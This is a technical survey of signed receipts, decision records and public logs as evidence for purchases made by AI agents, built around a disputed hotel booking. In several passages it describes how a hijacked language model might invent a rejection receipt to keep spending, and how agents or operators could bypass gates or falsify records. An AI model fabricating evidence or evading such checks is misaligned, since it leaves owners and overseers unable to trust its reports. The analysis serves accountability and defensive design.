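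If a non-refundable booking gets through anyway, the hotel's signed checkout is the best evidence so far of what the hotel offered. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to the parties' commerce protocol, and the sample checkout in its documentation has a line for the returns policy. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2's designers recommend, the checkout mandate must contain the hotel's complete signed response, so that, according to UCP, the buyer's signature also covers the hotel's. Neither the hotel nor the operator can later claim that the hotel showed the agent different terms.

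AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a signed receipt for both success and failure. The checkout receipt contains the status, the issuer, the time, a reference (the hash of the closed mandate), and either an order number on success or an error code on failure. The payment receipt, defined in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, has the same core fields, plus a payment identifier and optional confirmation numbers from the processor and the network.

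Neither receipt states the amount, as in x402. The omission does little harm here because the receipt's reference identifies the mandate, which states the amount and the payee. No one could substitute a $290 mandate for a $480 one, because its hash would not match the reference.

The processor also learns little about the stay, because it sees the amount, the payee and the hash of the checkout but not the items. It could try to discover the items by hashing likely checkouts until one matched. To prevent this, AP2 requires the hotel to sign with a scheme that adds fresh randomness to every signature. The hash covers the signature, which nobody can guess.

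### Why the agent must wait for a rejection

In x402 an agent can finish its task without ever looking at a receipt. In AP2 it sometimes cannot continue without one.

Suppose the owner has approved one room for up to $300. The agent sends a hotel a closed mandate for $290, and the hotel does not answer. If the agent then sends a second hotel a mandate for $280, both hotels may accept, because the limit applies to each purchase separately and neither hotel knows about the other. The owner would pay $570 for two rooms.

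AP2 therefore forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection receipt for the previous one. The receipt is the first hotel's signed statement that it will not use the mandate, and the agent cannot safely try another hotel without it. The specification's wording covers any later mandate, which would also block the monthly payments that AP2 supports. The documentation's security section limits the rule to overlapping purchases under the same open mandate, which is presumably the intended meaning.

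A language model hijacked by hostile text might invent a rejection to keep spending. The documentation therefore requires the operator to protect receipts from the model, and suggests that ordinary code guard the agent's signing key and inspect each mandate before signing it. Even if a hotel never replies, the rule requires the agent to stop until the receipt arrives or the owner approves something new, which is inconvenient but better than a double booking.

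The rule constrains an honest operator whose agent misbehaves, but a dishonest operator controls the code that holds the key and could sign both mandates at once. The credential provider, the network and the processor may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

### Putting the purchase back together in a dispute

If the owner complains, whoever reviews the case collects both mandates and both receipts and carries out these checks:

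1. Verify the checkout mandate by the same rules the hotel had to follow, including the owner's limits.
2. Recompute the hash of the hotel's signed checkout from the checkout itself.
3. Compare the reference in the checkout receipt with the hash of the closed checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate, using the checkout hash to confirm that it paid for this purchase.
5. Compare the reference in the payment receipt with the hash of the closed payment mandate.

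The result, in AP2's wording, is evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That overstates the evidence when the owner was away, because the owner saw the limits but never the checkout. The checks show what the owner allowed, what the hotel offered, what the agent accepted, and that the hotel and processor both said yes, but not that the hotel had a room ready on the night.

The reviewer first needs the documents, but AP2 leaves their retention and retrieval out of scope, along with the dispute procedure. The agent and the hotel may be able to supply the checkout documents, and the agent, the credential provider, the network and the processor may be able to supply the payment documents. The owner is not listed as a source for either. According to the specification, an automated way to fetch the checkout mandate, with the checkout hash as the key, would be very useful, but version 0.2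 does not define one.

An owner whose operator and hotel both refuse to help can still turn to the credential provider. If the provider kept the payment mandate, it has a record of the $480 amount, the payee and the hash of the checkout. The provider cannot read the cancellation terms from the hash, but the hotel cannot pass off a checkout with different terms, because its hash would not match. For this one sale, the provider's copy does much of what a log entry would. The documentation instructs credential providers to store the payment receipt but specifies no retention period.

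This protection depends on the wallet being independent of the operator. AP2 allows one company to play several or all roles, and the documentation mentions an operator that acts as its own credential provider. An operator can also sign mandates on the owner's behalf, after getting the owner's consent on its own screen, if the hotel and processor trust it. The record of the owner's $300 limit is then only the operator's claim. An owner who wants evidence against the operator would need a wallet from another company and a signing key outside the operator's control. In Sello, the owner needs an outside token issuer for the same reason.

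### Records built on top of the payment

Dogru's draft, Cedulon, builds on x402 and AP2. In Dogru's view, they lack a record that an outsider can retrieve and compare with the payment system's own records. Before payment, the seller's offer goes into a signed "trade manifest", and a policy check refuses any spending the rules do not allow. After payment, a "receipt issuer" signs a spend receipt. Like an x402 receipt, it identifies the payer, but it adds most of what x402 leaves out by default: the payee, the amount, the currency, a hash of the offer, a payment reference and the outcome. It also includes hashes of the spending policy and the previous receipt.

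The receipt issuer is whichever party signs, and in Dogru's architecture it works on the buyer's side, beside the software that makes the payment. Cedulon's spend receipt therefore counts as a counterparty receipt here only if the payee adds the optional countersignature. The countersignature can include a hash of the delivered bytes, which a verifier compares with a hash in the manifest. This comparison can settle a dispute over a data file whose exact contents the seller fixed in advance, but not one over a hotel stay or a live query whose answer nobody knows before payment.

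Auditors then compare the receipts with an authenticated list of settlements from the payment system to find any payment without a receipt. The result covers one account, one payment system and one period. It is conditional unless the auditor obtained the payment system's key independently. Registering receipts in a SCITT log is optional.

A-Comm (2026), a company founded by former Visa executives, published a draft of the A-Comm Evidence Protocol in July 2026. The protocol links each step of a purchase, from the shopper's intent to fulfilment, in a hash chain that it seals when the payment is authorised. Any party can export and re-verify the record. The company's announcement does not identify who signs the record or mention a public log. The signer matters because a party that builds and seals a chain alone can also build a different one, as ATI concedes of its own log.

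The Legal Context Protocol deals most directly with the hotel dispute. The Paypers reports that the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger launched it to add terms, governing law and a route for complaints to existing payment protocols. It needs no intermediary or blockchain, and any organisation with a web server can adopt it. According to PYMNTS, it records the merchant's terms and what the agent agreed to, and pauses costly or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. PYMNTS gives the example of a shopper who allows $3,000 for a holiday and gets a non-refundable fare. Neither outlet says who signs the record.

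| Scheme | Who signs the record of the purchase | Public log | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 receipts | The server that took the payment | None | Software available; each seller chooses whether to switch it on |
| AP2 version 0.2 | The merchant and the payment processor | None | Specification and sample code published; standards work continues |
| Cedulon | A receipt issuer; the payee may countersign | Optional | Individual draft, revised in September |
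| A-Comm Evidence Protocol | Not named in the announcement | None mentioned | Draft; comments closed on 14 August |
| Legal Context Protocol | Not named in the launch reports | Not required | Specification and reference implementation published |

Only x402 and AP2 come with software and a full account of who signs what, and there is little evidence of live use for either. x402's documentation lists signed receipts as an optional extension, and in its sample code sellers switch them on separately for each priced address on their servers. The documentation gives no count of sellers that have switched them on. AP2's documentation includes demonstration purchases, some by card and one through x402, but no figures for real ones. AP2's designers have handed further standardisation to two working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

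## The views that the operator, both sides or an intermediary should sign

Sello, x402 and AP2 all need the hotel to sign something, and there is little evidence yet that hotels do. If the agent's own operator blocks a booking attempt, the hotel never learns of it and has nothing to sign. Other proposals therefore have the operator, both parties to a delegated task, or an intermediary sign instead.

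Many of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which lapse after six months unless renewed. The four drafts described below are individual submissions, and none is an adopted standard.

### The operator signs what its own gate decided

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley 2026, version 03, August) specifies a signed record of each decision on whether an agent may use a tool. A small program, typically a Model Context Protocol proxy, sits between the agent and its tools. It checks each call against the operator's policy, allows or blocks it, and signs a record of its decision. Farley calls this record a receipt, but "decision record" is a clearer name because no counterparty signs it.

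Suppose the policy forbids bookings above the owner's limit, and the gate stops the agent's call to the booking tool for the $480 room. The record contains the tool's name, the decision "deny", a reason code, a hash of the policy in force, the time and the signer's identifier. It can also include the hash of the previous record, which links the records in a chain.

The best argument for this approach is that it requires nothing from anyone outside the operator. An operator could install the gate today and have a record of every call that goes through it, to any hotel. The gate would also cover actions with no counterparty, such as deleting a file on the owner's laptop, and it would record the calls it refuses, which no hotel could do. If it refused an agent's attempts to book rooms at $480, $520 and $900 within ten minutes, the owner would want to know that something had gone wrong with the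 agent, even though no money moved.

Farley lists eleven existing implementations, among them plug-ins for several common agent frameworks. Eight come from Farley's own projects. The other three are a Microsoft toolkit that reads and checks records but does not sign any, a policy engine from Amazon, and the public log Rekor.

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, argues that any such gate should intercept each action before it happens and then allow, deny, modify or defer it, or ask for further authorisation. The gate should also consider the agent's earlier actions. An agent may have permission to read a customer database and to send email, but reading the database and then emailing an outsider could be a data leak. The signed record at the end links the action, its context, the decision and the outcome.

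Like Figuera, Errico assumes that hostile text may have taken over the software that runs the agent, so the gate has to be separate from that software. The specification allows the gate to be placed in a protocol gateway, the agent's development kit, the operating system kernel or the vendor's own product. Code inside the agent's own process is the easiest to add, but it is also the easiest for a hijacked agent to interfere with.

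A separate gate therefore protects well against a hijacked agent, but much less against a dishonest operator, who writes the policy, runs the gate and holds the signing key. If the agent did book the non-refundable room, the operator could sign a record of a $290 room with free cancellation, and the signature would be valid. The signature still has some value, because an operator that gives the owner the record at 14:02, before anyone complains, cannot replace it later. But the operator can still give the owner a false record at that time, or produce no record at all.

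### An outside custodian for the operator's records

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, tries to prevent the operator from changing its account of what an agent did. The operator signs a record of every "material action", such as a payment, a contract or a use of regulated data, and sends it to a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent. The custodian runs the log and checks that each record has the next number in the sequence and the hash of the previous record. It rejects any record captured more than 300 seconds before submission. The April version (00) expires on 15 October 2026.

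The operator cannot change a record after the custodian has admitted it, which is an improvement over a private trace. But the time limit is weaker than it looks, because the operator also writes the capture time. It could spend a day deciding what to record about the $480 booking and then enter a capture time of one minute ago.

Emirdag also argues that a gap in the numbering would expose an attacker who suppresses records, even one who controls the program that captures them. That holds for a record that already has a number. But if the capture program skips the booking, the next action gets the number the booking would have had, leaving no gap. Emirdag recommends keeping the signing key in separate hardware, which would stop an attacker from stealing the key, but the hardware would still sign whatever the capture program sent.

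Emirdag's scheme can record an action as completed, failed, partially completed, reversed or awaiting confirmation, but not as refused by the gate. It therefore gives up one of the main advantages of operator-signed records. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who collude can fabricate, suppress or change evidence without being detected by anyone who relies on that custodian.

### What Toraman says an operator's record does not prove

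Toraman (2026) supports these records but is candid about their limits. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (version 01, 15 August) defines a signed record for each action that passes the operator's gate. The record contains one of seven verdicts: allowed, blocked, deferred, executed, failed, rolled back or simulated.

An "executed" verdict records only that the gate dispatched or attempted the request, so it could also describe a booking that the hotel then turned down. Farley similarly warns that "allow" shows that the policy permitted the call, not that the tool ran. Showing that the tool ran requires a second record, written after the call returns.

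Toraman separates three claims that people tend to run together. For the hotel they would be:

- The owner approved this exact booking before it happened.
- The hotel's system reported that the booking succeeded.
- The hotel really had the room ready on the night.

The operator's record may contain an approver's name, but that is only a label the operator wrote. The record does not establish what the hotel reported or whether the room was there. Nor does it prove that the recorded inputs were true or complete, that the agent acted correctly, or that nothing happened outside the gate. The operator also chooses the timestamp, and an entry that lists the principal's class as "HUMAN" does not identify any person.

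One of Toraman's examples shows how much the record depends on the signer's honesty. The format lets an operator mark an action as a simulation, and software that checks the record will reject it if the markings contradict one another. But if an operator consistently marks a real action, such as the $480 booking, as simulated, no verifier can contradict the record. According to Toraman, the record cannot provide independent proof of an outcome because its issuer is "never independent of itself".

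For payments, Toraman points to a companion draft for checking the operator's claim against a public ledger. That check would confirm that $480 moved, but not the terms of the payment. The reference software does not yet add the fields that a SCITT log requires, so a log may refuse its records. Nobody has published a reproducible demonstration of registering one of these records with an outside log.

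In Farley's format, an entry in the record can include a claim signed by another authority, such as an administrator's statement that the agent had the right to use certain data. Farley allows a reader to count the claim as independent only if the key belongs to someone outside the signer's control and the reader got the key from a source other than the record. Otherwise the operator could create a second key and use it to corroborate its own record.

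### The party that delegated the task signs too

*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) includes a second signature in its receipt format, XAIP. The format is meant to show how a tool behaved the last several times an agent called it. Version 03 of the draft, dated 2 July, is active at the IETF, but only as an individual document.

The two signers are the agent that did the work and the caller, meaning whoever delegated the work to it. The tool or service signs nothing. So the hotel example needs one more party. Suppose the owner's own assistant passes the task to an agent at a travel company:

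1. The assistant asks for a refundable room at no more than $300.
2. The travel company's agent books the $480 room at the hotel.
3. That agent writes a record with ten fields, including both agents' identities, the tool's name, hashes of the task and the result, whether the call succeeded, and the time.
4. It signs the record and sends the same text to the assistant.
5. The assistant should check that the record names it and that the hash matches the task it sent. It then signs, or declines to.

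If only the travel company signed, it could have put the hash of any task in the record, such as "any room under $500". When the assistant signs too, the company cannot claim that the assistant asked for something else, and the assistant cannot claim to have set a stricter limit than it did. This would settle many arguments between an owner and an outside agent, because the record fixes the instruction that both sides accepted.

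The assistant's signature is much weaker evidence of the result. The assistant may never have seen the hotel's page, and xkumakichi states that a co-signature does not imply that the caller checked the result. "Success" means only that the call met the travel agent's own criterion, which might be that the hotel returned a booking number, so the co-signed receipt does not help settle a dispute about the cancellation terms.

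The assistant's signature may be missing for several reasons. The assistant may have declined to sign because the record was wrong, or because the record was accurate but inconvenient. It may have been offline. The travel company may never have asked it to sign, or may have invented the whole task. The format has no field to distinguish these cases. xkumakichi sensibly advises giving such a record less weight, but this lets the assistant weaken a true record by not signing it. A signed objection would be more informative than a missing signature, but the format does not define one.

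The exchange is also uneven because the caller receives the text to sign but not the agent's signature on it. The assistant therefore has nothing to show an arbitrator unless the travel company publishes or sends the finished record.

xkumakichi notes that two signatures are not two witnesses if one operator controls both keys. The format even allows the caller and the agent to be the same party when there was no delegation. And two separate parties who collude can co-sign a record of a call that never took place.

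### The agent and its gate both sign

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) uses a second signature for another purpose. Its framework, AgentBound, checks each action against the agent's credentials, the owner's signed rules, and a description of what the action does on the site and whether it can be undone. It then applies the strictest of the three judgments.

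If the credentials allow purchases up to $500 but the owner's rules require approval for any non-refundable room above $300, the result for the $480 room is "review". The agent signs the record of the proposed booking. The enforcement service then signs the record, the agent's signature and the decision together. Anyone with the same versions of the rules can rerun the evaluation and check whether the result is "review".

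Here the second signature ties the request to the decision. Without the agent's signature, the service could have made up the request. If only the agent signed, nothing would show that anyone had checked the rules, and a booking that bypassed the service might look the same.

The hotel signs nothing in this scheme either, so the record shows what the agent proposed and the result of checking that proposal against the rules, but not the hotel's reply. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the service or its keys and that no action can bypass the service. If one company runs both the agent and the service, it holds both keys. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for the framework but have not yet published results.

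### If the agent and the hotel both signed

Neither XAIP nor AgentBound collects a signature from the hotel, and the hotel's signature is the one the owner most needs. The gain from two signatures is easiest to see if the agent signs its request and the hotel signs a record that contains the signed request:

| Signatures on the $480 booking | What the signers cannot later deny | What remains open |
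|---|---|---|
| Agent only | That the agent's key asked for this room at this price | Whether the request reached the hotel, and what the hotel answered |
| Hotel only | That the hotel gave this account of the request and its reply | Whether the agent sent that request |
| Both | That the agent asked for this and the hotel gave this answer | Whether the hotel kept its word, and whether the owner wanted the room |

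If a hotel's receipt has to include the agent's signed request, the hotel can't invent a request, so it can say the agent chose the non-refundable rate only if the agent did. AP2 gets close to this when the agent signs a mandate that contains the hotel's signed checkout. The agent's signature still proves only that someone used the agent's key, so a hijacked agent's signature on the wrong booking would be just as valid.

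### A proxy that forwards the call and signs what it saw

A third party can take the place of Farley's gate. ArkForge's *How to Add Cryptographic Receipts to Every MCP Tool Call* (2026) describes one such commercial service. The developer sends each outgoing call to ArkForge's server with the address of the intended service, and ArkForge makes the call and returns the response. ArkForge also signs a record containing hashes of the request and response, gets a certified timestamp from an outside authority, and enters the record in Rekor. Adding the service takes one helper function and about one changed line per tool, and the first 500 records a month are free.

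The case for a proxy is that it works for both sides of a conversation without belonging to either. It would record the $480 price and the cancellation terms in the hotel's reply, and the hotel would not have to change anything. Neither the hotel nor the operator could alter the record afterwards.

ArkForge describes its signature, the timestamp authority and the public log as three independent witnesses. But only ArkForge saw the call, so the owner relies on ArkForge alone for the record's content. The other two can confirm only that a record existed at a certain time.

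Like any gateway, the proxy records only the calls sent through it, so an operator can hide a booking by contacting the hotel directly. An operator could also send a call through the proxy to its own server that imitates the hotel's. To rule this out, the record has to include the address that the proxy called, which is not among the fields that ArkForge lists. The proxy also reduces privacy because it reads everything that passes through it.

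### Proofs about a web session

TLSNotary, an open-source project, removes the need to let the intermediary read the traffic. It is meant to let someone prove what a website sent them without the website's help.

TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, lets the agent's software confirm that a reply came from the hotel, but a saved copy of the conversation does not by itself prove this to anyone else. The hotel's server proves its identity when the connection opens, and both ends then protect their messages with the same secret keys. The agent's software could therefore use its copy of the keys to write a reply that looks as if it came from the hotel.

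TLSNotary deals with this by splitting the agent's end of the connection between the agent's software and a notary. In outline:

1. The agent's software and the notary open the connection to the hotel's server together. Each holds a share of the secret keys and neither has the whole. The server sees one ordinary visitor.
2. They encrypt the agent's request jointly, with a technique called secure two-party computation. It lets two computers calculate a result without showing each other their inputs, so the notary does not learn what the request says.
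3. The hotel's server sends its encrypted reply with a code that authenticates it. Nobody can forge that code with only one share of the keys.
4. The agent's software commits to the encrypted conversation, so that it can no longer change it. Only then does it get the rest of the key material.
5. The notary signs a short statement about the session, including the time and the commitments to its contents.
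6. Later, the owner shows an arbitrator the notary's statement and selected parts of the conversation, such as the price and the cancellation terms, and keeps the card number hidden. The arbitrator checks the notary's signature, the hotel's certificate and the match between the revealed text and the commitments.

The result is similar to a signed receipt, except that the hotel never agreed to give it. It shows that the hotel's server sent the words "non-refundable, $480" in this session. As with a signed receipt, the words could be false.

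An arbitrator who did not take part in the session has to trust the notary. If the notary colludes with the agent's side, the two can put the keys together and forge any reply. A dishonest notary could also invent a session by playing both parts. But a notary that only wants to spy on an honest user learns very little, whereas a proxy like ArkForge's reads everything. In a variant that uses fewer resources, the notary relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy, and the user later proves what it contains. This works only if nobody can tamper with the connection between the notary and the website.

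Someone also has to decide to notarise the session. For the original booking, that is normally the operator, who has no reason to notarise a booking it wants to hide. An owner with a login to the hotel's site could notarise the booking page a week later, which may be the most practical use of notarisation in the hotel dispute. But the record would capture what the hotel says then, which may differ from what it showed the agent at 14:02.

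The main drawback is bandwidth. In 2025 TLSNotary's developers estimated that the user's side would have to upload about 25 MB per session, plus about 10 MB for each kilobyte it sends and 40 KB for each kilobyte it receives. For a 1 KB request and a 100 KB page, that is roughly 39 MB, or more than 80,000 times the size of a Sello receipt. An owner might accept that much traffic for one disputed hotel booking, but probably not for an agent that makes thousands of small calls a day. At the time of the estimate, the software also worked only with TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol.

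### Who signs, who has to help, and who can lie

| Signer | Cooperation needed | Actions covered | Who can lie undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (Farley, Toraman, Errico) | None outside the operator | Every call that passes the gate, including refused ones | The operator |
| Operator, with an outside custodian (Emirdag) | A custodian | Material actions that the operator submits, but not refusals | The operator when it writes the record; afterwards, only the operator and custodian together |
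| Agent and enforcement service (Kaul and colleagues) | None outside the party that runs them | Every action that passes the service, including denied ones | Whoever controls both keys |
| Executing agent and caller (xkumakichi) | The caller, who may decline | Tool calls that one party delegates to another | The two together; the executing agent alone, about anything the caller did not check |
| Hotel (Sello, x402) | The hotel | Requests that reach a participating hotel; for x402, only paid ones | The hotel |
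| Agent and hotel (AP2) | Both, and the payment companies | Purchases | The two together; the hotel alone, about what it will deliver |
| Proxy (ArkForge) | The operator, who routes the calls | Calls that go through the proxy | The proxy |
| Notary of a web session (TLSNotary) | A notary, and whoever runs the session | Sessions that someone chooses to notarise | The notary, alone or with the user's side; the hotel, about the truth of its own page |

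## What a receipt proves, and what a public log adds

Suppose the owner does get the hotel's signature. They hold a Sello receipt for the $480 room, timed at 14:02, and copies of the request and the reply that match its hashes. The hotel refuses a refund, and the owner takes the case to an arbitrator. The two sides could disagree about any of five claims:

1. The agent sent this request.
2. The hotel received it.
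3. The request was within the agent's authority.
4. The hotel did what it signed.
5. The room was as described.

### Five claims in one dispute

An arbitrator should treat the receipt differently depending on which side relies on it. The owner can use it as an admission by the hotel, which can say little in reply except that someone stole its signing key. When the hotel relies on it, the receipt is only the hotel's account of events, though the hotel can no longer change it.

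Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of signed records in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department. When agents from different organisations deal with one another, each organisation's logs stop at its own boundary. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the record of what its own agents did and that all of them share a tamper-evident log. They write that the signature "does not prove the action happened". It records that the signer committed to the record's accuracy. That commitment still has some value, because a hotel that signed "$480" at 14:02 can't claim three weeks later that the price was $520.

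If the hotel denies receiving the booking, the receipt proves that it did. The receipt only supports the claim that the agent requested the booking, because a hotel that has seen the agent's token could write a receipt for another booking that the agent never requested. Only the agent's own signature on the request would rule this out.

Even then, the arbitrator needs to know whose agent it was. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) separates the link between an action and an agent from the link between the agent and a legal person, and leaves it to a legal proceeding to connect the two. The paper adds that the person identified this way may not be the one responsible, as when someone registers an agent in a stand-in's name.

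The hotel's receipt does not settle the third claim because the hotel never saw the $300 limit. Wagner and Mushahwar, who advise companies on payment disputes, give an example on Mondaq of a shopper who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes. The agent stays within budget but buys a pair the shopper would never have chosen. A receipt from the shop would not settle that dispute, which is about what the shopper told the agent to do.

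A receipt can still help by recording when an agent acted. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's receipt would show when the agent agreed, and the company's own access records would show when the limit changed, so both are needed to establish that the deal came after the change.

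Alshammari and Bahsi instead use a chain of signed grants as evidence of authority. The owner might permit the operator to book one refundable room, and the operator would pass that permission to the agent. Each grant lists its issuer, recipient, scope and expiry time, along with the hash of the message it covers. Every permission in a later grant must appear unchanged in the previous grant, so nobody can pass on more than they received. An AP2 mandate does a similar job for a purchase.

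The fourth claim depends on the kind of action. A hotel that signs "your booking is confirmed" has mostly confirmed the booking by signing, because the statement commits the hotel. The same goes for an offer or a refusal. But keeping a room free on the night, deleting a file and sending a parcel are separate acts from signing, so the signature covers only a report of them. In the body of a Sello receipt, the service sets the status field to "success", "error" or "denied".

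No receipt can settle the fifth claim, but the signed reply proves how the hotel described the room. If the hotel promised a sea view in that reply, it cannot later say that it offered a courtyard room, and the owner only has to prove what the window looked out on.

| Claim | What the hotel's receipt does | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent this request | Supports it | The agent's signature on the request |
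| The hotel received it | Settles it against the hotel | Nothing, unless someone stole the hotel's key |
| The request was within the agent's authority | Leaves it open | A limit that the owner signed |
| The hotel did what it signed | Settles that the hotel confirmed the booking, but not that it kept the room | The hotel's reservation records, or the guest's arrival |
| The room was as described | Leaves it open, but fixes the description | Photographs or an inspection |

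### Tying a reply to the exact request

All of this assumes that the arbitrator can tell which request the hotel was answering, since a signed "confirmed" is of little use if the hotel can claim it answered a different request. Sello solves this by putting both hashes in the receipt. An ordinary web server can get much the same result with *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), the IETF's standard for signing web traffic.

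Under the standard, the signer lists the parts of the message it wants to cover, writes each part's value on its own line, and signs the resulting text. The verifier rebuilds the same text from the message and checks the signature against it. When a server signs a reply, it can add lines taken from the request, each marked `req`. For the hotel, the text might look like this:

```
"@status": 201
"content-digest": [hash of the hotel's reply]
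"@method";req: POST
"@authority";req: hotel.example
"@path";req: /bookings
"@query";req: ?rate=nonrefundable
"content-digest";req: [hash of the agent's request]
"@signature-params": [the list of parts, the time, the key's identifier]
```

If anyone substitutes a request for the refundable rate, the `@query` line (the part of the web address after the question mark) changes and the signature no longer matches. A server can also sign a refusal this way. In the standard's example, a server signs a reply saying it is too busy to help, whereas an x402 server signs a receipt only after a successful payment.

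The reply does not repeat the request, so someone has to keep the original, or nobody can check the signature. (A Sello signature can be checked without either message, although the hashes are then of little use.) The server also chooses which parts the signature covers. In one example in the standard, the server leaves out the query. If the hotel did that, its signature would match both the refundable and the non-refundable request. A careful reader would notice the omission, because the signature includes a list of the parts it covers.

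The signature covers the request body only if the agent's software attached a hash of it. If an intermediary altered the request on its way to the hotel, the signature may fail to verify even though the sender and the hotel were both honest.

When the agent has signed its request, the standard advises the hotel against signing only the agent's signature as a stand-in for the content it covers. With some algorithms, an attacker can construct another message and key for which the same signature bytes are valid, so the hotel should sign each part that the agent signed. An application that needs to confirm receipt of a signature has to define a separate mechanism. The mistake is easy to make, and Kawasaki reported in *"signature";req and "signature-input";req are not recommended* that FAPI 2.0 Message Signing, a security profile for financial services, required the discouraged practice.

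Alshammari and Bahsi tested what goes wrong when one piece of evidence does not identify another exactly. In their healthcare example, an insurance claim depends on an earlier test result. Their earlier verifier accepted the claim in all 200 trials that paired it with a genuine but wrong result. They then added to the claim a signed reference containing the result's hash, its sender's key and its place in the log. The new verifier rejected all 200 wrong pairs and still accepted the 350 correct ones. The trials reused ten synthetic cases, so they show that the fix works but not how often the problem would arise. An x402 receipt without a transaction hash has the same weakness, because someone can pair it with the wrong offer.

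### What the law presumes from an acknowledgement

Acknowledgements of receipt had a legal meaning long before AI agents. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce in 1996 as a template for national statutes. Article 14 applies mainly when the sender of a message has asked for an acknowledgement or the two sides have agreed on one. Its main rules are:

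- Any communication from the recipient, automated or not, can serve as the acknowledgement, and so can conduct that shows receipt. The parties may agree on a particular form instead.
- If the sender made the message conditional on an acknowledgement, the law treats the message as never sent until the acknowledgement arrives.
- If the sender set no such condition and hears nothing within a reasonable time, the sender can give notice, set a further deadline and then treat the message as never sent.
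- Once the acknowledgement arrives, the law presumes that the recipient received the message. It does not presume that the message received matches the one sent.
- The article does not deal with the other legal consequences of the message or its acknowledgement.

An ordinary confirmation page would therefore count, even without a signature. A signed receipt adds evidence that the message received matches the message sent, which the article expressly does not presume. An arbitrator can check this by comparing the hash in the receipt with a hash of the agent's copy of the request.

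Owners could use the rule about conditional messages by having their agents state in each request that the booking depends on a signed receipt. If the hotel sent no acknowledgement, it could not rely on the request. But the hotel might argue that charging the card was an acknowledgement by conduct, so the owner would need the hotel to agree beforehand that only a signed receipt counts.

Article 13 is less favourable to the owner. Between sender and recipient, it treats a message as the sender's if it came from a system that the sender, or someone on the sender's behalf, programmed to operate automatically. An owner who tells the hotel that the agent broke a private $300 limit would probably lose under that rule, and would have a better claim against the operator.

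According to UNCITRAL's page on the Model Law, it binds nobody until a state enacts it, and a later convention amended some of its provisions. In June 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) reported on work to combine its electronic commerce texts into one.

The European Union's eIDAS regulation gives much stronger legal effect to records from electronic registered delivery services, which transmit data between third parties and keep evidence of sending and receipt. Under Article 43, a court may not reject data sent through such a service solely because it is electronic or because the service lacks "qualified" status. If the service is qualified, the law presumes, unless someone proves otherwise, that the data is intact, the identified sender sent it, the identified addressee received it, and the recorded dates and times are accurate.

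Article 44 sets the conditions for that status. A supervised trust service provider must run the service, identify the sender with a high level of confidence, and identify the addressee before delivery. It must also seal the data against undetected changes, flag any change it has to make, and use qualified timestamps.

The presumption would largely resolve the first two claims in the hotel dispute, but not the other three. It would not apply to the hotel's own receipt, because the hotel is a party to the exchange, not an intermediary. A court could still admit the receipt and decide how much weight to give it. An intermediary such as ArkForge is closer to the role the regulation describes, but would have to obtain qualified status.

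### What publication adds

An owner who holds a valid receipt doesn't need a log to prove what the hotel signed. A public log could add three benefits, some stronger than others.

A public log adds a time that the hotel doesn't set. If the hotel writes a receipt after a complaint and dates it a week earlier, the time at which the log accepted it exposes the delay. The log's time shows only that the receipt existed by then, not when the booking happened, and it depends on the log's operator. Alshammari and Bahsi treat the time on a log's signed root as a statement by its signer, not as independent evidence of when an event took place.

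A receipt doesn't have to be published to prove that it existed by a certain time. A timestamping authority can sign the receipt's hash and the current time without seeing the receipt or publishing anything.

In x402 and AP2, the receipt normally passes through the agent's side, which could lose it. With Sello, the owner can find the receipt in the log even if the operator deletes everything. This is the best reason to publish receipts, but the benefit comes from the hotel bypassing the operator, which it could also do by sending the receipt straight to an address in the token. With a log, the hotel does not need to reach the owner's server, and the owner does not need to run one. The owner does have to keep the token and the private key, and a log might not return every entry.

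**A public log can help reveal conflicting receipts.** Suppose the hotel gives the owner a receipt for a refundable room and later shows the card company a receipt for a non-refundable one, both with valid signatures. Without a log, the owner learns of the second receipt only if the card company passes it on. With a log, the owner could find both, but only if the hotel published them under the same token reference. The hotel has no reason to do that voluntarily, and outsiders cannot compare the receipts because the hotel encrypted them.

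The benefit therefore depends on arbitrators and card companies accepting only receipts logged under the token's reference. The hotel would then have to publish the second version where the owner could see it or give up using it as evidence. Certificate logs work the same way, since browsers reject certificates without a valid SCT. Nobody yet enforces such a rule for receipts.

### Keeping the evidence private

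Alternatively, the parties can keep the evidence themselves. In Alshammari and Bahsi's design, the receiving side assembles a bundle for each message, which a reviewer can check offline years later, even if the companies' systems no longer exist. The bundle contains the signed message, proof that a log includes it and the log's signed root. Depending on the parties' agreed policy, it also contains a witness's countersignature, the grants of authority and the admission receipt. This gives the parties much of the protection of a log without letting the public search it.

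The bundles are small and quick to check. Typical ones in the tests were about 5 to 7 kilobytes and took about 0.3 seconds to check, including the time to start the program. Checking took about 0.85 seconds when the history of witnessed roots had 1,200 records instead of 80. In a test of the receipts, the verifier matched the expected result in all 2,000 checks, including 1,500 that it had to reject, but these were also repeated checks of ten synthetic cases.

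A reviewer of private evidence depends on good record-keeping. Alshammari and Bahsi require organisations to keep every old public key with its dates of validity, and to record any revocation. That would prevent the problem with x402, where a hotel can remove a key from its website after a complaint. But the prototype does not automate this record-keeping, and it accepts the supplied key registry without checking it.

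Its witness is also not independent. It has its own key but signs inside the same process as the log, under the same administration, so whoever runs that process could rewrite both. A hotel that ran both could do the same. Finally, the reviewer can draw no conclusion without a bundle.

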